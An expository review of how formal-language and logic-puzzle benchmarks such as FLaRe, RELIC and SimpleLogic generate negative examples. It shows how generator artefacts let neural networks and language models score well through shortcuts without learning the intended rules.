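FLaRe has 18 languages, seven of them regular. Each language has a training set of 10,000 strings of 0 to 40 symbols and a test set of 5,010 strings of 0 to 500 symbols. Butoi and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers, each with five layers and about 64,000 weights. The next table gives selected results, each the best test accuracy among 40 networks. Training for these networks also used some strings of up to 80 symbols to decide when to stop.

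| Language | Members | Transformer | Simple recurrent | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | `01` repeated any number of times | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Dyck-(2,3) | Two kinds of bracket, correctly nested at most three deep | 82% | 100% | 98% |
| Modular Arithmetic | A calculation and its result modulo 5 | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Cycle Navigation | Moves on a ring and the final square | 93% | 93% | 93% |
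| Majority | More 1s than 0s | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Marked Reversal | A binary string, `#`, and the string reversed | 87% | 95% | 95% |
| Unmarked Reversal | The same without `#` | 63% | 81% | 88% |

Picking the best of 40 by test accuracy is generous, but it suits Butoi and colleagues' question of whether each design can reach a solution at all. Majority was the only non-regular language on which any network scored 100% after rounding.

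### Why Cycle Navigation stops at 93%

Butoi and colleagues examined the Cycle Navigation strings on which the networks did worst. All three architectures had trouble with negatives that had the right format (some moves followed by one digit) but ended in the wrong digit.

About half the test strings are negative, so a network that scores 93% and makes errors only on negatives accepts about 14% of the negatives (0.07 / 0.5).

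The generator's rules let us estimate how many negatives have the right format. Only about one in 200 million random strings of length 20 consists of 19 moves followed by a digit, so almost all negatives with the right format must come from editing members. The next table shows the effect of a single edit on a long member, ignoring the rare edits that touch the final digit.

| Edit | Still a member | Right format, wrong digit | Wrong format |
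|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Replacement | 0% | 28.6% | 71.4% |
| Insertion | 12.5% | 25.0% | 62.5% |
| Average | 15.3% | 40.1% | 44.6% |

Deleting a move, for instance, leaves the string correct if the move was a stay, as a third of moves are. Further edits make it more likely that a stray digit has broken the format. Averaged over the geometric distribution, 27.7% of edited strings have the right format and the wrong digit. Another 10.6% are still members, and the generator discards them. Once the random strings are added, strings with the right format make up 14.6% of all negatives.

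A program that checked only the format would accept all of these and score about 92.7%. The best networks scored 93.4%, and chance variation in the test set could explain most of the difference. Butoi and colleagues combined three network designs, four training objectives and two validation sets, and reported the run with the lowest validation loss for each of the 24 combinations. On shorter held-out strings, of up to 40 symbols, 21 of the 24 networks scored exactly 94.6%. One would expect such close agreement if nearly all of them ignored the digit's value, but not if each had learned the arithmetic imperfectly in its own way.

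A lack of right-format negatives in the training set can't explain this, because by the same estimate it contained roughly 700 of them, and most of the networks scored only about 93% on the training set itself. Butoi and colleagues report that larger networks, more adversarial examples and more training data didn't help.

Cycle Navigation is not obviously beyond the networks either. In earlier experiments by Delétang and colleagues, recurrent networks and LSTMs had to output the final square instead of checking it, and did so perfectly. Butoi and colleagues suggest that having to check the format as well may make their version harder. But Modular Arithmetic also requires a format check and a running value modulo 5, and simple recurrent networks scored 99.7% on it. One difference is that multiplying by zero in Modular Arithmetic cancels everything before it, so the result of a long calculation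 usually depends only on its last part. In Cycle Navigation every left or right move matters, as every symbol does in parity, and a network gains little from tracking only some of them.

One of the three exceptions, a transformer with an extra training objective, scored 98.7% on short held-out strings, which it could do only by rejecting most of the wrong digits. It scored 76.7% on long strings. Ranking networks by the long-string score therefore places a format checker above a network that had learned much of the rule for short strings.

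### Format checks in other languages

Similar estimates are possible for other languages, such as Marked Reversal, whose members contain exactly one `#`. A deletion never adds another `#`, a replacement adds one with probability ½, and an insertion adds one with probability ⅓. A single edit therefore leaves one `#` with probability (1 + ½ + ⅔) / 3 = 72.2%, and averaging over the number of edits gives 56.5%. Half the negatives are edited strings, and almost none of the long random strings has exactly one `#`. A rule that only counts `#` symbols would therefore accept 28.3% of the negatives and score 85.9%.

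The estimate is the same for Marked Copy and Odds First. In Marked Copy, the string after `#` repeats the string before it. In Odds First, the string after `#` lists the symbols from the odd positions of the first string, followed by those from the even positions. The right-hand column shows the best reported scores.

| Rule | Languages | Estimated score | Networks with similar scores |
|---|---|---|---|
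| Even length | Unmarked Reversal | 77% | Simple recurrent and LSTM without extra objectives, 76% |
| Exactly one `#` | The three with `#` | 86% | Transformer, 86–87% |
| Exactly one `#`, odd length | The three with `#` | 95% | Simple recurrent, 95% |
| One `#`, exactly in the middle | The three with `#` | 96% | LSTM, 95–96% |

None of these rules requires comparing the two halves of the string. That comparison would have been difficult for a recurrent network, which has to carry the whole first half, up to about 250 symbols, in a small memory. A network that scores 95% on Marked Reversal may therefore not be checking for reversal at all. The recurrent networks' lead of about eight points over the transformer may come only from their ability to tell odd lengths from even ones.

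Different mistakes can produce the same score, so matching scores don't prove that the networks follow these rules. Flipping one bit in the second half of each member and using the results as negatives would test this directly. All three rules about `#` would then score 50%.

### Near misses remain hard

Butoi and colleagues also examined how a transformer's errors depend on a string's edit distance from the nearest member. They tested two languages, Repeat 01 and Dyck-(2,3), using 50 negative strings of up to 500 symbols. For each string they measured cross-entropy, which rises as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. The transformer did worst on strings one or two edits from the language.

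About a quarter of the negatives the transformer trained on were made by a single edit to a member, and another eighth by two edits. MLRegTest's pairs of strings one edit apart had already been hard for networks trained on random strings, but this transformer had trained on well over a thousand near misses.

However, the near misses in training had at most 40 symbols. On held-out Dyck-(2,3) strings of that length, the transformers scored between 96.7% and 99.5%, while none exceeded 82% on the long test. Their errors on both languages also increased with length. The low scores may therefore come from the difficulty of recognising a single error in a string much longer than any in training, but 50 strings are too few to separate the two effects.

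Repeat 01 has only 21 members of up to 40 symbols, so the roughly 5,000 positive examples in its training set are copies of 21 strings. A network can score perfectly at those lengths by memorising the 21 strings, so only longer strings test whether it has learned the repeating pattern.

### Limits of making negatives by editing

The number of edits made to a member is only an upper bound on the resulting string's distance from the language. The worked example took two edits to reach `>>>>2`, but one replacement turns that into the member `>>>>4`. In Cycle Navigation, any negative with the right format is one edit from a member, even if the generator changed ten of its moves. A tester who wants negatives at a particular distance must measure the distance after editing. Butoi and colleagues do this for regular languages with an algorithm that finds the fewest edits that turn the string into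 a member.

Even the true edit distance is a poor guide to which part of the rule a negative tests. For example, `>>=3>2` and `>>=<>4` are both one edit from `>>=<>2`. A network can reject the first without following any moves, because there is a digit among them, but it has to do the arithmetic to reject the second.

When almost every string is a member, the membership check in step 5 rejects nearly every proposal. For example, in the language of binary strings that contain at least one 0, only one of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20 is a non-member, so random proposals would need about a million attempts to find it. Editing would rarely help, because a random member usually has about ten 0s, and the edits would have to remove them all. MLRegTest avoids this problem by building an automaton for the non-members and sampling from it directly, but Butoi and colleagues note that this technique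 isn't available for many larger classes of language. They confined FLaRe to languages with plenty of non-members.

### Testing without negatives

Some researchers avoid the problem of choosing negatives by using only members. In next-symbol prediction, the network receives a member one symbol at a time and predicts at each point which symbols could come next and whether the string could end there. For a regular language, the tester can get the correct answers from the language's automaton.

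Predicting which symbols can come next, and whether the string can end, could in principle replace the membership task. Every non-member either has a symbol that no member could have after the same beginning, or ends where no member could end. A network that predicted correctly after every possible beginning of a member would therefore reject every non-member. Butoi and colleagues also penalise symbols that the network wrongly allows, which avoids the flaw that Adriaensen and Maene found in sequence accuracy.

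The method tests more in some languages than in others. In Marked Reversal, only one symbol is correct at each point after `#`, so the network has to reverse the string. In Unmarked Reversal, any binary string can be the first half of a member, so 0 and 1 are always both possible and the network only has to predict whether the string could end. A member of 500 symbols could end at an average of about three of its 501 points. A network that always answered "0 or 1, but not the end" would get about 99.8% of the individual predictions right without comparing any symbols.

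Next-symbol prediction also never trains the network on strings that already contain an error. A network can do well at it and still behave unpredictably after an error, which matters if the network later has to classify whole strings.

Butoi and colleagues tested two extra training objectives alongside the membership task, next-symbol prediction and language modelling (predicting the probability of each next symbol). Neither helped reliably. In experiments that trained only on strings of up to 40 symbols, the membership task alone gave the best average in 28 of the 54 combinations of language and network design. One exception was Even Pairs, whose members begin and end with the same symbol. Simple recurrent networks stayed near chance on it when trained on membership alone, but some reached 100% when next-symbol prediction was added.

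In Cycle Navigation, the objective is a strong hint, because the only digit that can come next is the number of the current square. The transformer that learned much of the arithmetic on short strings had trained with this hint. The simple recurrent networks and LSTMs that trained with it still scored only 94.6% or 94.7% there.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues go further and drop membership altogether. They generate strings from an automaton whose moves have known probabilities, train a language model on them, and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. If p(w) is the automaton's probability for string w and q(w) is the model's, the divergence is

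Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)],

which is zero only if the distributions match. The sum gives no weight to strings that the automaton can't produce, so non-members count only through the probability they take away from members. A model that gave 1% of its probability to non-members and was otherwise perfect would have a divergence of about 0.01.

The way a program samples its positives can also distort the results of this kind of test. In one experiment by Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, an automaton produced either strings of a's, which theory predicts transformers will learn easily, or strings with an odd number of b's, which should be hard. Changing how often each kind appeared also changed the typical length of the strings, so a poor result on the second kind could reflect its rarity, the lengths or the difficulty of parity. They built a sampler that fixes how often a chosen part of the automaton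 occurs without changing its other probabilities. In a separate experiment with many larger automata, the relationship between frequency and performance reversed when they controlled the frequency this way.

### Negatives that are well formed but false

Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) later reused FLaRe's way of making negatives in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*. For most of their languages, the negatives were random strings and edited members. They compared ordinary transformers with looped ones, which repeat their middle layers more times for longer inputs. They trained on a million strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on 2,000 strings of up to 500.

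One of these languages was the same as Unmarked Reversal. The ordinary transformer scored 68%, the looped one 67%, and a looped one with extra blank symbols for working space 72%. If half the negatives were random, as in FLaRe, all three did worse than a program that checks whether the length is even.

A Boolean formula combines the values true and false with "and" and "or", and it is a member if it evaluates to true. For the negatives, Jerad and colleagues used well-formed formulas that evaluate to false instead of random edits of members. Random edits would mostly produce strings that aren't formulas, and a network could reject those without evaluating anything. Jerad and colleagues argue that their bracket languages already test whether a network can handle nesting. A format check scores 50% on this task, compared with 93% on Cycle Navigation.

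The three networks scored 80%, 78% and 81% on formulas in ordinary notation, where the operator stands between its operands. On formulas in postfix notation, where the operator follows its operands ("true or false" becomes `T F ∨`), the ordinary transformer scored 67% and both looped transformers scored 75%. Jerad and colleagues had proved that a looped transformer can evaluate any postfix formula and that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't. They consider the looped transformers' eight-point gain consistent with this proof.

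Well-formed negatives can also leave a shortcut. The last symbol of a postfix formula is its outermost operator. If the generator picks every value and operator by a fair coin flip, each operand is true half the time, so a formula ending in `∨` (or) is true three times out of four and one ending in `∧` (and) is true one time out of four. The rule "accept if the last symbol is `∨`" would then score 75%, the same as the looped transformers. The match may be a coincidence, since the formulas may not have come from fair coin flips. A tester could check whether the transformers rely on this rule by using equal numbers of true and false formulas for each final operator, which would lower the rule's score to 50%.

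## Language models given the grammar in the prompt

The networks that Butoi and colleagues trained had to infer each language from labelled strings, so they could use any difference the generator left between the classes. A large language model does not need labelled strings, because its prompt can state the grammar. In *RELIC* (Recognition of Languages In-Context), Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models a new context-free grammar and a string, and asked whether the grammar generates the string. The best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 70.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

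### Random grammars and random negatives

A RELIC grammar has branching rules, which replace one symbol with two others, and word rules, which replace a symbol with a word of the language. Petty and colleagues illustrate the task with a tiny grammar. Its branching rules are S → A B, A → C D and B → E F, and its word rules turn C, D, E and F into `t43`, `t51`, `t66` and `t72`. The grammar generates only `t43 t51 t66 t72`, so `t51 t43 t66 t72` is not in the language.

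The benchmark's grammars are mostly much larger. The generator sets a maximum number of words, symbols, branching rules and word rules, draws the rules at random, and removes any that can't help produce a string. Petty and colleagues made about 1,000 grammars with fewer than 500 of each item and kept the 200 in which the four counts were least correlated, which makes their effects easier to separate.

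For each grammar, the target was ten positives and ten negatives at every length from 1 to 50 words. The program makes a positive by starting from the start symbol S and picking at random among the rules for each symbol until only words remain, so it can't choose the length in advance. It makes a negative by fixing the length, drawing each word independently (a unigram model), and discarding the string if the grammar can generate it.

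The two classes therefore have different length distributions. Some grammars generate few or no strings of certain lengths. For example, S always branches, so no member has just one word, and every one-word string in the benchmark is a negative. In their analysis, Petty and colleagues give the two classes equal weight overall, which stops a model from gaining by always choosing the more common answer. But they don't equalise the classes at each length, so length still helps predict the class. If a grammar generated only strings of 2 to 25 words, and the negatives were spread evenly from 1 to 50, accepting every string in the grammar's range would give the right answer for all the positives and 52% of the negatives, or 76% overall. Petty and colleagues consider this acceptable because a model sees only the grammar and one string, and would have to work out the possible lengths from the grammar's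 rules.

### Why the prompt contains no labelled examples

If the prompt included labelled strings, a model could classify new strings by the word sequences they contain, as the n-gram classifiers in the Omphalos contest did, without using the grammar. Petty and colleagues leave out labelled examples for this reason. Examples might raise accuracy, but nobody could tell whether the models had become better at following the rules.

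In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025), language models given examples from random three-state automata did worse than simple n-gram baselines.

Examples belong in the prompt if the aim is to test whether a model can infer a language. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) gave models only member strings, with no grammar or instructions, and tested whether they assigned higher probability to new members than to non-members. The non-members included both edited members and random strings of similar lengths. Recognising patterns in the examples is the intended task there, whereas in RELIC it would let a model bypass the task.

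A model given no labels may not use a generator artefact, even one that predicts the answer perfectly. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, asked five DeepSeek models whether strings of up to 500 brackets were correctly nested. Their program made each negative example by deleting one bracket from a correctly nested string, so only the correctly nested strings had even lengths. Accepting all the even-length strings and rejecting the rest would have scored 100%. A model can work out that an odd number of brackets can't balance, but without labels it has no reason to think that every even-length string in the test is correctly nested.

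Laber and colleagues argue that the models didn't use this shortcut, because nearly all the larger models' answers contained the word "stack", which suggests the standard algorithm. That is weak evidence, since a model can mention a stack and still reach its answer another way. The larger models' estimated accuracy on very long strings is stronger evidence. It was close to 50%, which rules out a reliable check of length, although they may have counted the brackets inaccurately.

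Keeping labels out of the prompt is less effective at preventing shortcut learning if the model has already trained on similar problems. *Reasoning Core* (2025), an environment for training language models by reinforcement learning, includes a task in which the model receives a grammar and decides whether a string has one parse, several or none. The generator either follows the grammar to produce a string or perturbs one. A model rewarded for correct answers could learn to recognise the perturbations, even if no prompt contained a labelled example.

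Petty and colleagues tried a small version of this by training two of the Gemma 3 models on RELIC problems with the correct answers. Accuracy didn't improve significantly, so these models neither learned to apply the grammars nor found a useful shortcut. They were the smallest models in the study, with about one and four billion weights, and a larger model might have found a shortcut.

### Larger grammars and longer strings

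The next table gives the average accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63.4% |
| o4-mini | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9% |

Only the top three were clearly better than chance, given standard errors of 1.9 to 4.5 percentage points. Petty and colleagues ran the five OpenAI models in April and May 2025.

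Some models did well on small grammars, but accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of branching rules, and with nearly 500 of them every model was at or below chance. Accuracy also dropped rapidly once strings reached a certain length, between 5 and 15 words depending on the model. Mostly the same grammars and strings were hard for each model, but GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini often differed from the rest. Those two accepted more strings as length increased, and nearly all of them at 50 words, whereas GPT-4.1 rejected most strings at every length.

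Length matters so much because the work needed to parse a string correctly grows roughly with the cube of its length. A standard parser goes through every run of neighbouring words, from the shortest to the longest, and records which symbols can generate it. A branching rule can generate a run if the run splits into two parts that the rule's two symbols can generate. A string of ℓ words has (ℓ³ − ℓ)/6 combinations of a run and a place to split it, which is 20 for five words, 286 for twelve and 20,825 for fifty. If the parser checks each one against 500 branching rules, a fifty-word string takes about ten million checks. A short program can do this quickly and always gets the right answer, but a language model without such a program has to reason through the steps in text.

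### What the models wrote before answering

Every model except o3 and o4-mini showed its full reasoning. On small problems, some models followed the rules correctly. For example, GPT-4.1-mini had to decide whether a grammar generated `t30 t24 t24 t23 t4`. It started from the rule S → NT5 NT2, tried the possible places to split the string, and found that NT5 could produce the first four words and NT2 the last.

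Other traces show how the reasoning went wrong. All three of these come from the DeepSeek model:

- It began by looking for a derivation, then turned to the string's length and counted 41 words in a list of 46. When it returned to the grammar, it rejected the string because a symbol called NT1 could directly produce `t1` but not the second word, `t104`. NT1 could have produced `t104` through other rules, and the string was in fact a member.
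- Given the single word `t136`, it wandered into rules involving other words and accepted the string because `t136` seemed valid. No single word can be a member of a RELIC language.
- It rejected a string for not containing `t27`, a word that wasn't in the grammar either. The string was a non-member, so this nonsensical test gave the right answer.

To measure how common guessing was, Petty and colleagues asked GPT-5 to classify the traces of the three GPT-4.1 models. A trace counted as rule-based only if it gave a full derivation or rigorously showed that none existed. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 83% of 62 traces. The share of rule-based answers peaked on very short strings and fell quickly as strings got longer. GPT-5 classified strategies without checking every step, so some of the rule-based answers may have contained errors.

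The amount of text the models produced followed a similar pattern. It peaked on strings of about 4 words for GPT-4.1-nano and 12 for o3, then declined, although the correct procedure needs more steps for longer strings. Lack of space can't explain the decline, because output peaked at roughly a tenth of the token limit. Petty and colleagues conclude that o3 and o4-mini also switched to guessing in their hidden reasoning, which they call "quiet quitting". Guessing is the more likely explanation because accuracy was falling too. Shorter traces alone wouldn't show it, since a long random string may have an obvious flaw that allows a quick and valid rejection.

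### Heuristics that no labels taught

The RELIC prompts contained no labels, so the models could not have learned a wrong rule from them as a network can from its training labels. Any heuristic the models used was one they already had or turned to when the correct procedure became too long.

A model might, for example, come to the task assuming that a string probably belongs to the language if the grammar contains all its words. Petty and colleagues mention this assumption in their instructions to GPT-5. A model that relied on it would score 50% on RELIC, because the generator builds the negatives from the grammar's own words.

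A model that parses short strings correctly but guesses on long ones already interprets the task as intended, so changing the negatives wouldn't make it parse the long strings. To do that, the model would have to reason for longer, make fewer mistakes, or write and run a program.

Heuristics that score close to 50% are too weak to count as shortcuts, so RELIC's low scores are good evidence that these models failed to apply the grammars. Random negatives probably made the test easier than it could have been.

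A high score would be harder to interpret. In the tiny grammar above, a model could infer that a member must start with `t43` and end with `t72`, and accept every four-word string that does. Only 15 of the 255 four-word non-members from that vocabulary pass this check, so the model would score 97.1% against random negatives of that length. This shortcut uses only part of the grammar, and removing labelled examples from the prompt does not prevent it. A near miss such as `t43 t66 t66 t72` would expose it. Larger grammars often allow many different first and last words, which would make the check less effective.

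RELIC's software can make near misses by minimally editing strings in the language, as FLaRe does with random edits. Petty and colleagues didn't report results on near misses because the models already did so badly on the easier negatives, but they recommend using near misses to test more advanced models.

### Results from newer models

There seems to be no published retest of RELIC with newer models, and no published score on its near-miss negatives. The journal version of *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for the same eight models. Its scores describe the models of early 2025 and don't show how well current ones would do.

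*Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) reports the closest newer test. The prompts defined a small programming language for a simulated robot, with meaningless tokens such as `v_xkqm` as keywords. The models judged whether each of 200 programs, with up to ten levels of nesting, was valid. The invalid programs contained errors such as mismatched delimiters, illegal nesting or wrong vocabulary. Qwen3-235B scored 92.0%, DeepSeek-V3.2 86.0%, GPT-5-mini 83.5% and GPT-5.2 75.0%.

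These scores are much higher than those on RELIC, but the robot language has far fewer rules than most RELIC grammars, and its loops and conditions resemble those of ordinary programming languages. A model can also catch some of the errors without parsing, by counting delimiters or looking up keywords. The difference in scores therefore doesn't measure how much models have improved. When the same models turned detailed instructions into programs, only 40.0% of Qwen3-235B's programs and 68.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's were grammatical.

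Asking models for output also avoids the problem of choosing negative examples. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) gave models a grammar that defines two languages and asked them to translate sentences from one into the other. An answer counted only if it matched the correct translation exactly, so guesses would almost never be right. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but their accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards thousands of rules. The models often chose the wrong word from the target language, invented words or left words untranslated.

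*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) still tests whether models can tell if a string belongs to a language, but also requires them to give the steps, such as each change to a stack, which a program can check. A model that guesses the right label would still have to produce a valid sequence of steps. Performance fell as the languages required more powerful kinds of memory.

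## Logic puzzles whose size gives away the answer

RELIC put the rules in the prompt and gave no labelled examples. The earlier task SimpleLogic also wrote out its rules in full, but its designers trained a network on several hundred thousand labelled puzzles. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, reported that the network answered at least 95% of new puzzles correctly at every difficulty level, but did little better than chance on the hardest puzzles from a second generator. This was partly because the number of rules in a puzzle helps to predict its answer.

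### Facts, rules and a query

A SimpleLogic puzzle gives some facts about a person and some if-then rules, and asks whether a further statement follows. Here is a small one:

- Facts: Alice is kind. Alice is tired.
- Rules: If kind, then calm. If calm and tired, then quiet. If proud, then brave. If brave and kind, then proud.
- Query: Alice is quiet?

Forward chaining solves any such puzzle by applying every rule whose conditions already hold, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating until nothing new appears. Here "kind" gives "calm", and "calm" and "tired" together give "quiet", so the label is true. A false label means only that the query can't be proved. For example, the label for "Alice is brave?" would be false, because "brave" needs "proud" and "proud" needs "brave".

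The real puzzles have between 5 and 30 properties, drawn from a list of 150 adjectives whose ordinary meanings don't affect the puzzle. Each puzzle has up to four times as many rules as properties, and each rule has one to three conditions. The reasoning depth, from 0 to 6, is the number of steps in the shortest proof. For a false query, it is roughly how far back one must trace the rules to be sure that no proof exists.

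Zhang and colleagues used BERT, a transformer from 2018 that reads the whole puzzle at once and answers true or false. They first proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every puzzle that needs at most n − 2 steps, if it has the right weights. In their construction, the first layer separates the rules, and later layers each carry out one round of forward chaining. In each round, the layer checks whether each condition of each rule matches a conclusion that is already true, and a rule's conclusion becomes true once all its conditions are. The standard BERT has 12 layers, enough for ten steps, and the version they built by hand solved every puzzle. Unlike with parity, then, a low score can't be explained by the transformer being unable to represent the solution.

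### Two generators for the same puzzles

More than 99.99% of all possible puzzles have 30 properties and 120 rules, so a program that chose uniformly among them would almost always pick one of that size. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two generators that produce a wider range of sizes, and each can produce any puzzle in SimpleLogic.

Rule-Priority chooses the numbers of properties, facts and rules at random, fills in the facts and rules at random, and picks a query. It then computes the label by forward chaining.

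Label-Priority works in the opposite order, choosing the labels before the rules. It arranges the properties in layers and randomly labels each property true or false. The true properties in the first layer become the facts. For every property above the first layer, it adds a rule whose conditions come from the layer below and have the same label as that property, so every true property has a proof. It then adds random rules, skipping any that would derive a false property from true ones.

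One of the published Label-Priority puzzles has ten properties, 36 rules and a single fact, that Alice is frail. Four more properties follow from that fact. The other five, including the query "disgusted", do not. Twenty of the rules have one of these five as their conclusion, but each of those rules requires another of the five, so none of them can be applied. Three rules have "disgusted" as their conclusion, so a network that accepted any query that was the conclusion of several rules would get this puzzle wrong.

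Zhang and colleagues drew 80,000 puzzles of each depth from each generator, or 560,000 per generator, and set some aside for testing. They trained one BERT on each generator's puzzles and another on a mixture of both. They also made a modified Label-Priority generator that tends to give a property more alternative proofs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
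|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
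| Both | Modified Label-Priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The right answer to a puzzle doesn't depend on which program wrote it, so a network that had learned forward chaining would do well on both sets. The Rule-Priority network did well on Label-Priority puzzles up to depth 2, then got steadily worse. The Label-Priority network did worse on Rule-Priority puzzles, scoring 66.9% at depth 1, where a proof takes a single step. Label-Priority puzzles aren't too hard for BERT, since the network trained on them scored 99.0% at depth 6. A single network trained on a mixture of the two sets could also handle both kinds, but its accuracy fell to 55.2% when the generator changed slightly.

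Testing a network on puzzles from a different generator is useful because the tester doesn't have to guess the shortcut in advance, unlike with a feature-only baseline or a near miss. Failure shows that the network isn't following the intended rule, but doesn't show what it is doing instead. Success is weaker evidence that the network is following the rule, because both generators can share the cue it relies on.

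Training on a generator that can produce every puzzle does not ensure that a model learns the correct rule. Van den Broeck (2023), in *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*, put the number of possible puzzles at about 10^360, so 560,000 examples cover the space only in the sense that every puzzle had some chance of being drawn. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) gives a simple example of how little such coverage guarantees. For two random 20-bit numbers, the rules "the first is larger" and "the first is at least as large" disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens once in 2^20 = 1,048,576 pairs. György, Lattimore and colleagues prove in that paper that, with fewer than half that many examples, any learner has at least a one in four chance of failing to learn at least one of the two rules when that rule is the correct one.

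### Why more rules mean more true answers

Adding a rule to a puzzle can make more statements provable, but it never makes a provable statement unprovable. Logicians call this monotonicity. Suppose a generator fixes the properties, facts and query, writes a long list of random rules, and uses only the first n. Increasing n can only add provable statements, so the probability that the query is true either rises or stays the same.

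In the Rule-Priority data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of the puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Someone could therefore get most of the 80-rule puzzles right without reading them, by always answering "true". Puzzles with more facts are also more likely to be true. Puzzles with longer rules are less likely to be true, because a rule with three conditions is harder to trigger than a rule with one.

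Zhang and colleagues argue that the intuition assumes nothing about the generator, so any data set should show the pattern unless somebody designs it not to. They found the pattern in Rule-Priority, Label-Priority and uniformly sampled data. The curve was somewhat different in each, which would help to explain why a network that relied on it did badly on data sampled another way. But monotonicity only means that adding rules to a given puzzle cannot make a true query false. Whether puzzles with many rules are true more often than different puzzles with few rules depends on how the generator chooses the rules and the query.

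### Balancing by throwing puzzles away

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a version of the Rule-Priority data in which that number did not help predict the answer. The obvious method is to discard true puzzles at each rule count where they outnumber false ones. This would almost eliminate large puzzles from training, leaving only 339 of the 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules, compared with 6,822 puzzles with 38 rules.

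They therefore generated 5.6 million puzzles and kept a tenth of them, chosen so that half the puzzles with each number of rules were true and each number of rules stayed as common as before. This took 20 hours on a 40-core machine and covered only puzzles with up to 80 rules, about 90% of the data. Going up to 110 rules would have required more than 100 times the original data and about 200 hours.

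For half the puzzles of a given size to have the rarer answer, the generator has to produce about 0.5 / s times as many puzzles as are kept, where s is that answer's share of the puzzles generated at that size. At 80 rules, s is 7.3% and the factor is 6.8.

The next table compares the two networks at depth 6.

| Trained on | Rule-Priority | Balanced | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
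| Balanced | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The original network lost 7.2 points on the balanced puzzles, probably mostly but not entirely because it relied on the number of rules. Zhang and colleagues say that only this reliance can explain the drop, since the balanced puzzles were selected from the same generator's output. But the selection favours unusual puzzles, such as those with 80 rules and a query that still can't be proved, and these may be harder. Even the network trained on balanced data scored 2.6 points lower on them than on ordinary Rule-Priority puzzles.

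Balancing also raised the score on Label-Priority from 57.3% to 68.1%. But the gap between this score and each network's score on its own kind of puzzle only shrank from 38 points to 26, so the networks either had other shortcuts or had learned forward chaining imperfectly. Zhang and colleagues seem to have trained only one network on each data set. Starting weights alone made a large difference in the bracket experiments by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, so one comparison can't establish the size of the gain.

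### Can a tester remove every cue?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can identify and remove all such cues from the training data. Cues can also combine, and a combination usually predicts the answer better than any of its parts. They illustrate the cost by adding one condition at a time:

| Puzzles with | Share true | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts and an average rule length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
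| The same and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

(The average rule length counts the conclusion as well as the conditions, and treats each fact as a rule of length one.)

These figures are minimums, because each row covers only one combination of values and others may be more lopsided. With enough cues, some combinations will have almost no puzzles with the rarer answer, and balancing them by discarding puzzles will become impractical.

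That is a good argument against discarding, but a tester can change the generator instead. All three cues in the table depend only on the facts and rules, not on the query. György and colleagues wrote the facts and rules first, worked out which properties were provable, and then chose a provable one as the query with probability ½. For any puzzle that has both provable and unprovable properties, the two labels are then equally likely, so the number of rules, the number of facts, their lengths and any combination of these can't help predict the answer. The only puzzles lost are those in which all the properties are provable or none are.

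Cues that involve the query remain. With 80 random rules and 25 properties, each property is the conclusion of 3.2 rules on average, but about 4% are the conclusion of none. Those properties are unprovable unless they are facts, so a network could do well by counting the rules whose conclusion is the query. *JustLogic*, a later test of deduction in English, has a similar cue. Its possible answers are true, false and uncertain. *JustLogic* (2025) reports that a simple program scored 71.8% by answering "uncertain" whenever the query's statement didn't appear in the text, and otherwise checking for standard phrases of negation. With access to the generator's symbols, the program scored 79.6%, higher than seven of the ten language models tested.

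Editing the puzzles can remove some of the remaining cues. In the puzzle about Alice, changing "If calm and tired, then quiet" to "If calm and proud, then quiet" makes the query unprovable without changing the number of facts, rules, conditions or rules that conclude "quiet". On a test made of such pairs, like the near-miss pairs in MLRegTest, a model that used only those counts would score 50%. The edits could introduce an artefact of their own.

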